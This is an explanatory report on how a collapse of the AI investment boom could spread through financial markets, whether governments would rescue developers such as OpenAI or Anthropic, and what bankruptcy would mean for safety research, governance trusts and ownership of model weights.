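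Il Sole 24 Ore reported that by July 2026 some officials were discussing how a cut in technology companies' profit forecasts could set off a broad sell-off. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC Minutes, October 27-28, 2026* (2026) then recorded a wide review of financial risks. According to Cailianshe's *比加息更关键的纪要细节* (2026), a Chinese news report on the minutes, almost all the officials at that meeting discussed the danger that AI investments would disappoint investors. Most pointed out that AI debt had grown quickly, largely through complex and opaque arrangements, and a few worried that the exposure was concentrated in a small number of companies.

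Most officials also mentioned two ways a market fall could get worse. Hedge funds, which often trade with borrowed money, might have to sell quickly, and the dealers who normally buy from them might lack the capacity to do so. For example, a hedge fund with 100 of its own money and 400 of loans owns assets worth 500. If those assets lose 10 per cent of their value, the fund loses half of its own money and may have to sell assets to meet its lenders' demands, even if it owns no AI shares. Such selling could spread losses from AI to government bonds and other unrelated markets.

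In *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026), another Chinese account of the meeting, 李丹 reports that the Federal Reserve's staff drew attention to off-balance-sheet leases and circular financing, which they thought could amplify losses if AI disappointed. But they described the financial system as resilient overall, because banks had plenty of cash and households were in good financial shape. Some officials were less confident, noting that weaknesses in banks can appear suddenly after a reassuring assessment and that the Federal Reserve's data might not capture all of some institutions' exposures.

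Inflation makes the problem harder. Many officials said demand for AI equipment was straining supplies and raising the price of consumer technology, and almost all thought further interest rate increases would probably be appropriate. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, argued that the Federal Reserve has little influence over AI demand. To offset it, the central bank would have to squeeze people with mortgages and car loans, and small businesses that borrow to pay their staff.

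Higher interest rates hurt the companies with the weakest finances most. Amazon can absorb another percentage point of interest much more easily than CoreWeave, which already spends 23 cents of each dollar of revenue on interest. On $40 billion of debt, an extra percentage point would cost CoreWeave $400 million a year once all of it carried the new rate. If the Federal Reserve raised rates to cool the boom, it could therefore mainly hurt the firms through which losses would spread.

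If a developer failed and AI spending collapsed, some of the pressure on prices would disappear, giving the Federal Reserve more freedom to cut rates. It might still hesitate at first if energy prices were keeping inflation high. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reported that the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve had both drawn attention to these risks in the same week.

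### The dispute over a government backstop

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested at a conference that the government might provide "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" for AI chips. A guarantee would have made loans cheaper and let OpenAI borrow more against each chip. After strong criticism, she said that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that her choice of word had confused her point that government and industry both had a part to play.

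Such a guarantee costs the government something even if the borrower never defaults. Suppose OpenAI borrowed $10 billion at 11 per cent, and a guarantee reduced the rate to 5 per cent. OpenAI would save $600 million a year. If OpenAI had a 5 per cent chance of defaulting each year and lenders could recover 40 per cent of their money, the government would lose an average of $300 million a year. Unless the government charged a fee of that size, it would be subsidising the company.

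The White House rejected the idea within a day. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He said the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, and if one failed, others would take its place. Altman also denied that OpenAI had or wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He wrote, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," and added that the economy would be fine.

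OpenAI had asked for other kinds of help. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, it proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and the makers of their servers. It also suggested grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers of equipment such as transformers. Altman said OpenAI had discussed guarantees for American chip factories, which he distinguished from support for the company itself. The distinction is reasonable because a factory can serve many customers, but OpenAI would still have benefited from cheaper and more plentiful equipment.

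In January 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked OpenAI to promise that it would not seek a bailout. Later that year Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether the whole AI "ecosystem" was becoming too big to fail. That question is broader than whether the government would save OpenAI, because a government might let a developer fail and still feel compelled to help its suppliers or their lenders.

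The most concrete idea since then came from a few officials at the October meeting, who considered a new facility through which the Federal Reserve would buy assets specifically to protect financial stability. Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, said in November that any such programme should be temporary and that the Fed should sell the assets once markets were stable. A facility like this would support bond prices, not a particular AI company. Several other officials cautioned that monetary policy is the wrong tool for addressing swings in particular markets.

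Public money already supports parts of the AI supply chain. In August 2025 the American government converted grants and other funding into a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel. In February 2026 the American and Japanese governments announced that Japanese money would finance a $33 billion gas power plant in southern Ohio. SB Energy, which is also building OpenAI's Ohio campus, would operate the plant. Both decisions give governments a reason to care whether demand for AI computing lasts, though neither obliges them to rescue a developer.

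### What the government could legally do

American law allows the authorities to act much faster when a bank fails than when a technology company does.

| | A failing bank | A failing technology company |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes charge | The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Usually its own managers, under a bankruptcy judge |
| How fast | Often over a weekend | Months, though a court can approve urgent steps in days |
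| What protects customers | Insurance on deposits up to $250,000 | Nothing comparable, so customers who paid in advance become creditors |
| Who provides emergency money | A fund paid for by banks, and the Federal Reserve | Private lenders, unless the government finds the money and legal authority |
| Can officials protect everyone in an emergency? | Yes, under a special exception | Only through new legislation or a broad lending programme |

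The FDIC normally has to choose the cheapest way to handle a failed bank. It can sell the bank to another bank or run it temporarily through a "bridge bank". An exception allows it to protect all depositors if the Treasury secretary, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC's board agree that the cheapest option would endanger the financial system. They used this exception in March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, although the bank's shareholders lost their money.

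Since 2010 the FDIC has also been able to take over other large financial companies if an ordinary bankruptcy would threaten financial stability. This power applies only to companies that earn at least 85 per cent of their revenue from financial activities, so it would not cover OpenAI, Anthropic, CoreWeave or Oracle.

The Federal Reserve can lend to non-financial companies in an emergency, but Congress restricted that power after the rescue of the insurer AIG in 2008. The lending must be part of a broad programme that is open to at least five companies and approved by the Treasury secretary. The programme cannot be designed to keep one company out of bankruptcy, and insolvent companies cannot borrow from it.

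In 2020 the Federal Reserve used this power to support the corporate bond market. It bought only about $14 billion of bonds and bond funds, but borrowing costs fell sharply once it announced the programme, because investors expected it to buy more if necessary. A similar programme could help Oracle even after a downgrade to junk, since the 2020 rules admitted some companies that had recently lost their investment-grade ratings. OpenAI would gain little directly, because it has no bonds to sell and no credit rating.

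Congress could pass a law to save a particular company, as it did for the car maker Chrysler in 1979. When Congress refused to do the same for General Motors and Chrysler in December 2008, the government used its bank rescue fund instead, putting about $80 billion into the car industry and losing roughly $10 billion. Rescuing OpenAI on its present plans could cost considerably more, because the company may need about $147 billion of new money by the end of 2030, and no fund like the one used in 2008 is available now.

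The General Motors case is also an example of government help that did not save shareholders, who lost almost everything. The company entered Chapter 11 in June 2009 with a government loan to keep its factories running, and a new company bought the healthy parts within about six weeks. At its expected 2026 rate of cash burn, OpenAI would need a loan of about $22 billion to keep running for six months. It would need less if it stopped training new models or rejected expensive contracts, and private lenders or Microsoft might provide the money.

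### Would a government rescue a developer?

The economic argument for a rescue is that it would protect thousands of firms and workers, not only OpenAI. If lenders could not tell which companies were exposed, they might refuse to lend even to healthy ones, and a $20 billion loan might prevent much larger losses. An economist at HSBC said in November 2026 that very little could be done to prevent a global recession if the AI boom collapsed. On that view, acting before a collapse would be far cheaper than trying to repair the damage afterward.

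But a rescue would achieve this only if the developer's failure was the main cause of the damage. If customers had stopped paying for AI, lending OpenAI money would delay its failure without creating demand for the data centres. The government would do more for the economy by keeping credit available to sound companies and supporting people who lost their jobs. If OpenAI had failed through mismanagement while demand was strong, its rivals could serve its customers and the economy would not need the rescue.

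Supporters would also appeal to national security. A government that considers itself in a race with China may not want a leading laboratory to close or its researchers to move abroad. This argument will probably carry more weight in Washington than the financial one. But the government could address these concerns without saving the company's shareholders. It could help an American buyer acquire the business or contract for the work it needs. It could also block a sale to a foreign buyer it considered a threat.

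Expecting a rescue would encourage lenders to take worse risks. Suppose a data-centre project has an even chance of earning 100 or losing 120. The average result is a loss of 10, so investors should refuse. If they expect the government to cover half of any loss, the average becomes a gain of 20, and they will fund it. Each new promise of support would therefore increase the amount of investment that might later need rescuing.

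A bailout would also be politically difficult, because the main beneficiaries would include Microsoft, SoftBank and Gulf sovereign wealth funds. In a Pew Research Center survey in the summer of 2026, 60 per cent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area, and Lichtenberg reports that a Senate candidate in Ohio won after advertisements called his opponent "the face of data centers". Many members of Congress would not want to explain a vote for an AI bailout to those voters.

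Daleep Singh feared contagion but did not believe the government would step in for OpenAI. He is probably right that it would not rescue both the company and its shareholders. The government is much more likely to support credit markets, as it did in 2020, or to help keep a bankrupt developer running while it looks for a buyer. If OpenAI and Anthropic failed together during a recession, officials might go further, but their first concern would be banks, insurers and the bond market, where they have the legal power to act and experience using it.

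## What would happen to safety work and control of the models

If a bankrupt developer kept operating while it looked for a buyer, it would not have to keep its safety researchers. The buyer could then own some of the most capable AI models in the world.

### What the developers spend on safety

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish a separate figure for safety spending. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its research on AI safety and interpretability (the study of how models work inside) in-house because it has commercial as well as public value. A bank is more likely to pay for a model that follows instructions and resists misuse, so a developer short of cash would have good reason to keep funding work on those qualities. It would have less reason to fund research on controlling systems that don't exist yet.

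Figures on safety staff are almost as scarce. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, estimated in August 2024 that the number of its staff working on long-term risks had fallen from about 30 to 16. In 2023, OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team called Superalignment, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI was then growing fast and raising billions of dollars, so safety work can be short of resources even when a developer has plenty of money.

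Cutting safety staff would barely help a company that is losing money as fast as OpenAI. If it had 500 safety researchers who each cost $1 million a year (both figures are assumptions), dismissing all of them would save $500 million a year, enough to cover about four days of its expected cash burn in 2026.

A developer short of cash would be more tempted to take away the computing power that safety researchers use. If a tenth of a $40 billion computing bill went on safety experiments, that $4 billion would equal about a month of cash burn. A developer with fixed minimum commitments could not cancel the capacity, but it could switch it from experiments to paying customers without dismissing anyone, and outsiders might not notice.

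### Charities that own shares in the developers

Researchers who lost their jobs at a developer might ask charities for funding, but much of the charities' money could disappear too. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26 per cent of OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025, and it promised to spend $25 billion, starting with health research and protection against AI risks. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, the foundation could raise that sum by selling 2 per cent of the company. At $400 billion it would have to sell more than 6 per cent, and in a bankruptcy its shares would probably be worth nothing.

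Donations linked to Anthropic depend just as heavily on its share price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources: a company fund that holds 5 per cent of the shares, shares pledged by employees and matched by Anthropic, and the 80 per cent of their shares that the seven founders have promised to give away. The table scales those figures to three share prices.

| Anthropic's share price | Company fund | Employees' pledges and Anthropic's match | Founders' pledges |
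|---|---|---|---|
| $95.00 (early trading on 19 November) | $80 billion | $76 billion | $128 billion |
| $87.64 (close on 23 November) | $74 billion | $70 billion | $118 billion |
| $43.82 (half of that) | $37 billion | $35 billion | $59 billion |

Between those two November dates, the first two sources lost $12 billion in value, probably more than grant-makers worldwide have ever spent on AI safety. The founders can withdraw their pledges, which are not legally binding. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Until then, they can do little to protect their gifts from a fall in the share price.

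Anthropic owns the company fund outright, through a limited liability company, because it wanted the freedom to give in different ways. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors could probably claim the fund's assets, most of which would be shares in the bankrupt company.

It is unclear how much of this money would go to AI safety, since Anthropic's staff are also interested in global health and animal welfare. Even 2 per cent of the $144 billion in the first two sources would come to $2.9 billion. Two of the largest existing safety funders, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are exposed as well, because both invested in Anthropic's first big funding round. A fall in AI shares could therefore reduce new and existing sources of grants at the same time, as FTX's collapse did on a smaller scale in 2022.

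### Do firms become less safe when money is short?

Evidence from other industries suggests that safety can suffer when a company's finances weaken. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose compared the finances and safety records of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating margin was five percentage points higher, it had about 5 per cent fewer accidents the following year, other things being equal. The link was clearest among the smaller airlines, and it existed even though all the airlines had to follow federal safety rules.

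Bad management might cause an airline both to lose money and to neglect maintenance, in which case the losses would not be the cause of its accidents. To address this problem, Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) used changes in cash that had little to do with how well a firm was run. One was a temporary tax cut, passed in 2004, on foreign profits that American companies brought home. Cohn and Wardlaw compared such changes with government injury records for individual workplaces. Injuries fell when firms gained cash, and rose when firms lost cash or took on more debt. Firms with more injuries were also worth substantially less, so cutting spending on safety may have cost shareholders more than it saved.

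The direction of the effect probably carries over to AI, because safety research, like aircraft maintenance, costs money now and prevents harm later. The size of the effect does not carry over. OpenAI's losses exceed its revenue, which is far outside the range of an ordinary airline's results. OpenAI also still had plenty of cash, while the airlines Rose studied could not count on investors to fund such losses. But authorities count plane crashes and workplace injuries, whereas a skipped safety test may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

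A company close to bankruptcy also has less to lose from causing a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would have bankrupted most AI start-ups of the time and left victims only partly compensated. Anthropic now has enough cash to pay such a claim, but a failing developer would not have. For example, if a developer with assets of 20 has a 1 per cent chance of causing damage of 100, the expected damage is 1, but the developer's own expected loss is only 0.2 because it cannot lose more than its assets. It would not pay 0.5 for a precaution that removed the risk, although a company with assets of 100 would.

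### Who decides in Chapter 11

The company's managers in a Chapter 11 bankruptcy would have to preserve its value for creditors and get the judge's approval for anything outside ordinary business, such as selling a model. A committee of unsecured creditors, probably including the largest cloud providers, could object. Whoever lent the company money to keep operating could insist on a quick sale.

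A court-approved sale usually takes five steps.

1. The developer finds a first bidder, whose offer sets a minimum price, and agrees to compensate it if another bidder wins.
2. The judge approves the auction rules, including who may bid and by when.
3. Bidders inspect the assets.
4. The developer holds the auction and picks the highest or otherwise best offer.
5. The judge hears objections and decides whether to approve the sale.

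The buyer can then take the assets "free and clear" of the seller's debts and most other claims, as Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains. This makes the assets more valuable but also lets the buyer leave unwanted obligations behind.

The words "otherwise best" give the developer a little freedom to choose a careful buyer. It could accept $10 billion from a careful company over $12 billion from a careless one if there were a one-in-four chance that regulators would block the higher bid. That bid would be worth only $9 billion on average. The developer would struggle to justify the same choice on safety grounds alone, because the creditors would receive $2 billion less.

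### What could happen to the weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy of them, the right software and enough chips can run the model. American law probably protects weights as trade secrets, and a bankrupt company can sell trade secrets. But judges have handled almost no such cases. The law firm Morgan Lewis could point only to Builder.ai, which filed for bankruptcy in 2025 and whose case was mainly about alleged fraud.

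Many smaller AI companies own only part of the technology they use. A company that has adapted another developer's model often controls the adaptation but not the underlying model, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models, so a buyer could acquire the models in full, but the companies may still depend on licences for patents, software or data. In the federal circuits that cover Delaware and California, a bankrupt company may be unable to keep a non-exclusive licence without the owner's consent, even if it doesn't plan to transfer the licence.

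A buyer of OpenAI might not be the only company able to use and sell its models, because Microsoft has a licence to use them until 2032. If OpenAI rejected that licence in bankruptcy, the law would generally let Microsoft keep using the technology as long as it continued to pay any royalties.

Theft may be a greater danger than a lawful sale. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, finds that developers promise to protect the weights of their more dangerous models against increasingly skilled attackers. That protection depends on specialists who might leave once their shares became worthless. Bidders would also want to examine the models before offering billions of dollars, and each inspection would be another chance for a leak.

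A buyer might also want the company's internal records. *The New Distressed Asset*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, says that archived staff messages and records of human feedback can be extremely valuable for training new models. At a frontier developer, these archives would include its methods for finding and suppressing dangerous abilities. Depending on how careful the buyer was, it could use these methods to make its own models safer or to remove the protections.

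### Character.AI's auction

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware in October 2026. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company offered its models, training data and users' private conversations for sale or license. The company had stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information.

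The conversations came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Some users had confided in chatbots that posed as therapists or doctors. The files also contained the risk scores the company had given to users it had flagged. The only bidder Character.AI had named was a company set up one day before Character.AI chose it, Constantin reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026).

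Forty-two attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, opposed the plan. The Bankruptcy Code gave them some support, because it requires an independent privacy expert to advise the judge before a company sells personal data it promised not to sell. Anthony Brown, Maryland's attorney general, asked the court to change the terms of the auction, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Jones wanted the court to go further and also pause the sale of the models until it knew whether the company had built them from data it had no right to use.

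The auction went ahead about seven weeks after the bankruptcy filing. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said the winner had bid more than $32 million and the court still had to approve the sale. The buyer would get adult users' data, but not the accounts or data of under-18s. The objections probably helped secure that exception.

A sale of OpenAI or Anthropic would attract many more objections and probably take longer. But the attorneys general could act on the chats because privacy law already covered them. No comparable rule requires an independent expert to advise a bankruptcy judge on whether a buyer can safely hold a dangerous model.

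### Safety promises and the bodies that enforce them

The developers' voluntary safety policies would probably not bind a buyer of their assets. These policies set out when a company will test its models and when it will stop developing or releasing them. They are mostly public statements, not contracts, and creditors would gain nothing by insisting on them.

A buyer might have few firm promises to abandon. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of twelve developers and found them too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had followed its policy. A company that adopted the best practices in the group would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Several developers had published fuller versions by July 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still concluded that the policies had "weak teeth".

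Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust should be harder to remove than a policy. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. One of them is Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust uses a special share to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. It does not run the company day to day (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so it would have to influence a sale mainly through those directors.

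Before Anthropic listed its shares, its charter required advance notice to the trust if the company planned to transfer a sufficiently capable model or if most of its shares were changing hands, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). The notice requirement did not by itself let the trust block either transaction.

Shareholders may also be able to overrule the trust while the company is healthy. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. They describe this as a failsafe that protects investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued in 2024 that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. After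 reading the 2026 prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust.

The trust's position would be much weaker in bankruptcy. It could normally keep electing directors at first, but those directors would have to look after creditors' interests. If creditors took over the company under a Chapter 11 plan, the plan would probably cancel the old shares, including the trust's.

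The Bankruptcy Code also requires the reorganised company's charter to prohibit non-voting shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google hold their Anthropic shares without ordinary votes. Under this rule, they could receive voting shares as creditors. If suppliers held three-quarters of the unsecured claims and the plan paid every unsecured creditor in shares, the suppliers would own and control three-quarters of the company. Competition authorities might object, but the trust would have little power to prevent this.

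The OpenAI Foundation would face much the same problem. It appoints OpenAI's directors, and its safety committee can delay the release of a model. A Chapter 11 plan could end both powers, although the foundation would survive as a separate charity. Before the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI made safety commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general could ask a judge to approve a sale only if the buyer accepts those commitments, but the judge might not agree.

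| What happens to the developer | Who controls the old company | Who controls the models |
|---|---|---|
| It raises money at a lower valuation | The same bodies, unless new investors demand changes | The developer |
| A company buys its shares | The buyer, once it replaces the board | The buyer |
| Creditors take over under a Chapter 11 plan | The creditors, in proportion to their new shares | The reorganised company |
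| It sells its assets in Chapter 11 | The same bodies, but with little left to oversee | The buyer |
| A rival hires most of its staff | The same bodies | The developer, and the rival too if it obtains a licence |

### Whether the law would follow the models

A bankrupt developer would still have to obey state law while it operated. Whether the same rules applied to a buyer would depend on how each law defines a developer.

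California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A new company that bought Claude's weights and only ran them could argue that it had trained nothing. In its first year, it might also fall below the law's revenue threshold of $500 million. A buyer such as Google or Microsoft could not avoid the law on either ground.

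The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 transferred a developer's duties to anyone who acquired full rights to its model. The state later agreed to amendments that brought the law closer to California's, so it is less certain that a buyer will take on those duties after the law takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act applies to whoever places a general-purpose model on the European market under their own name. A buyer that sold OpenAI's models there would therefore have to assess and reduce serious risks, and could be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A buyer that only used the models privately outside Europe could probably avoid these duties.

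Even where the rules apply, they leave companies considerable freedom to decide how cautious to be. In California, a new owner could replace the old safety policy with a weaker one as long as it published the change and its reasons.

### How a rival could take the staff without buying the company

OpenAI came close to losing most of its staff to Microsoft in November 2023. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power. "We are below them, above them, around them," its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that month. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any colleagues who wanted to follow. The board had full legal control of OpenAI but could not stop its staff from leaving. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept Microsoft's offer unless the board resigned, and Altman returned within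 days.

Four months later Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection, a developer that had raised $1.3 billion the previous summer. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection's investors got their money back, and the company turned to selling software to businesses. Most of its staff had moved from a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a social purpose alongside profit, to a company without that duty. The British competition authority decided the hiring counted as a merger but allowed it.

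A bankruptcy court could not make a developer's researchers stay, though it could stop creditors from seizing its computers. California bans most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and the Bankruptcy Code severely limits retention bonuses for top executives. Researchers could leave within days, while Character.AI needed seven weeks just to reach an auction. By the time a careful buyer won the models, the people who knew how to test and protect them might have left.

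The founders' special share at Anthropic would be vulnerable too. It carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, but lapses if the company that holds it has fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. If a rival hired five founders and they gave up their membership, the other shareholders would gain control of the general shareholder vote during the crisis.

OpenAI is now far larger than it was in 2023, so no rival could absorb all its staff as easily, especially in a slump. A rival would probably hire the researchers who could improve its products fastest. Safety teams might find jobs too, but they could be scattered across several companies, without access to the models they had been studying.

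### Could a collapse make AI safer?

Some people who fear advanced AI would welcome a slower industry. *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that a leading developer should close voluntarily and say that it doesn't know how to make its technology safe. The hope is that this sacrifice would persuade governments and rivals to take the danger seriously. A bankruptcy would not have the same effect, because most people would conclude that the developer had spent too much.

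The collapse could still slow progress by reducing the computing power available for training. The size of the effect depends on why the developer failed. In the example below, the developers start with a total of 100 units of computing power, and the one that fails uses 25 of them.

| | One badly managed developer fails | Demand for AI collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that rivals keep using | 75 | 50 |
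| Computing power that rivals take over | 20 | 5 |
| Total after the failure | 95 | 55 |
| Reduction | 5 per cent | 45 per cent |

In the first case, the race would continue at almost the same speed with one fewer competitor. In the second, governments and safety researchers would gain time, but safety budgets and charitable gifts would shrink. If the surviving companies protected product development and cut long-term safety research, they could end the slump with less capable models than expected but even weaker ways of controlling them.

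A failure could also concentrate control in fewer companies. Fewer developers might find it easier to agree on safety rules, but customers and governments would have fewer alternatives if one of them behaved badly. The worst outcome would be a quick sale to an owner that removed the models' safeguards or publicly released the weights, which nobody could recall once people had copied them. A large technology company would probably buy a well-known American developer that failed, so greater concentration seems more likely than a careless sale.

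### Preparing for a failure in advance

Regulators already make some companies plan for their own collapse. Large American banks must write "living wills" that explain how they could close without damaging the financial system, and in 2016 regulators rejected five banks' plans as not credible. Owners of nuclear power plants must set aside money to dismantle them, usually in trusts that other creditors cannot easily reach.

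A developer could use its wind-down plan to list every copy of its weights, the staff needed to guard them and the buyers it would consider. It could also name who would take over serious safety investigations still under way. Writing this down would take little effort and would help a judge who had only weeks to understand the company.

The developer would also need money to carry out the plan. If security and safety work cost $1 billion a year, a two-year reserve would be $2 billion, or about 3 per cent of what Anthropic owes for computing and other obligations in the year from October 2026. OpenAI would find that amount harder to spare, because it burns through $2 billion in cash in about 16 days.

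Such a reserve would work only if it held cash or government bonds in a trust that the developer did not own. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund meets neither condition. The developer would also have to create the reserve while it was financially healthy, because creditors can often reclaim money that an insolvent company gave away in the two years before bankruptcy, and sometimes earlier. Charities could protect themselves more simply by selling some of their AI shares while prices were high.

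Once a developer is bankrupt, its managers cannot normally destroy valuable assets such as the model weights without the court's permission, and creditors would object. A voluntary rule about who may buy the weights would be easier to keep than a plan to destroy them, but a judge might set it aside if it excluded the highest bidder.

Legislation would be more reliable. In 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled that a bankrupt company could not abandon a contaminated site in violation of laws that protected public health. Nuclear regulators must approve a new owner before a reactor licence is transferred. A similar law for the most dangerous models could require any buyer to prove it can secure them, and a bankruptcy judge would have to apply it. The main drawback is that few companies could meet a strict standard, so the models might go to one of the technology giants.

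Government custody of the weights would avoid that, but it would give officials direct control of a powerful technology. *A frontier AI company should shut down* predicts that the American government would demand a closing developer's weights, chips and research in any case, on national security grounds. It also suggests that developers secure the right to close for safety reasons before they list their shares. Anthropic has already listed, though its founders still hold most of the general vote. OpenAI has postponed its listing, so it can still write this right into its charter first.
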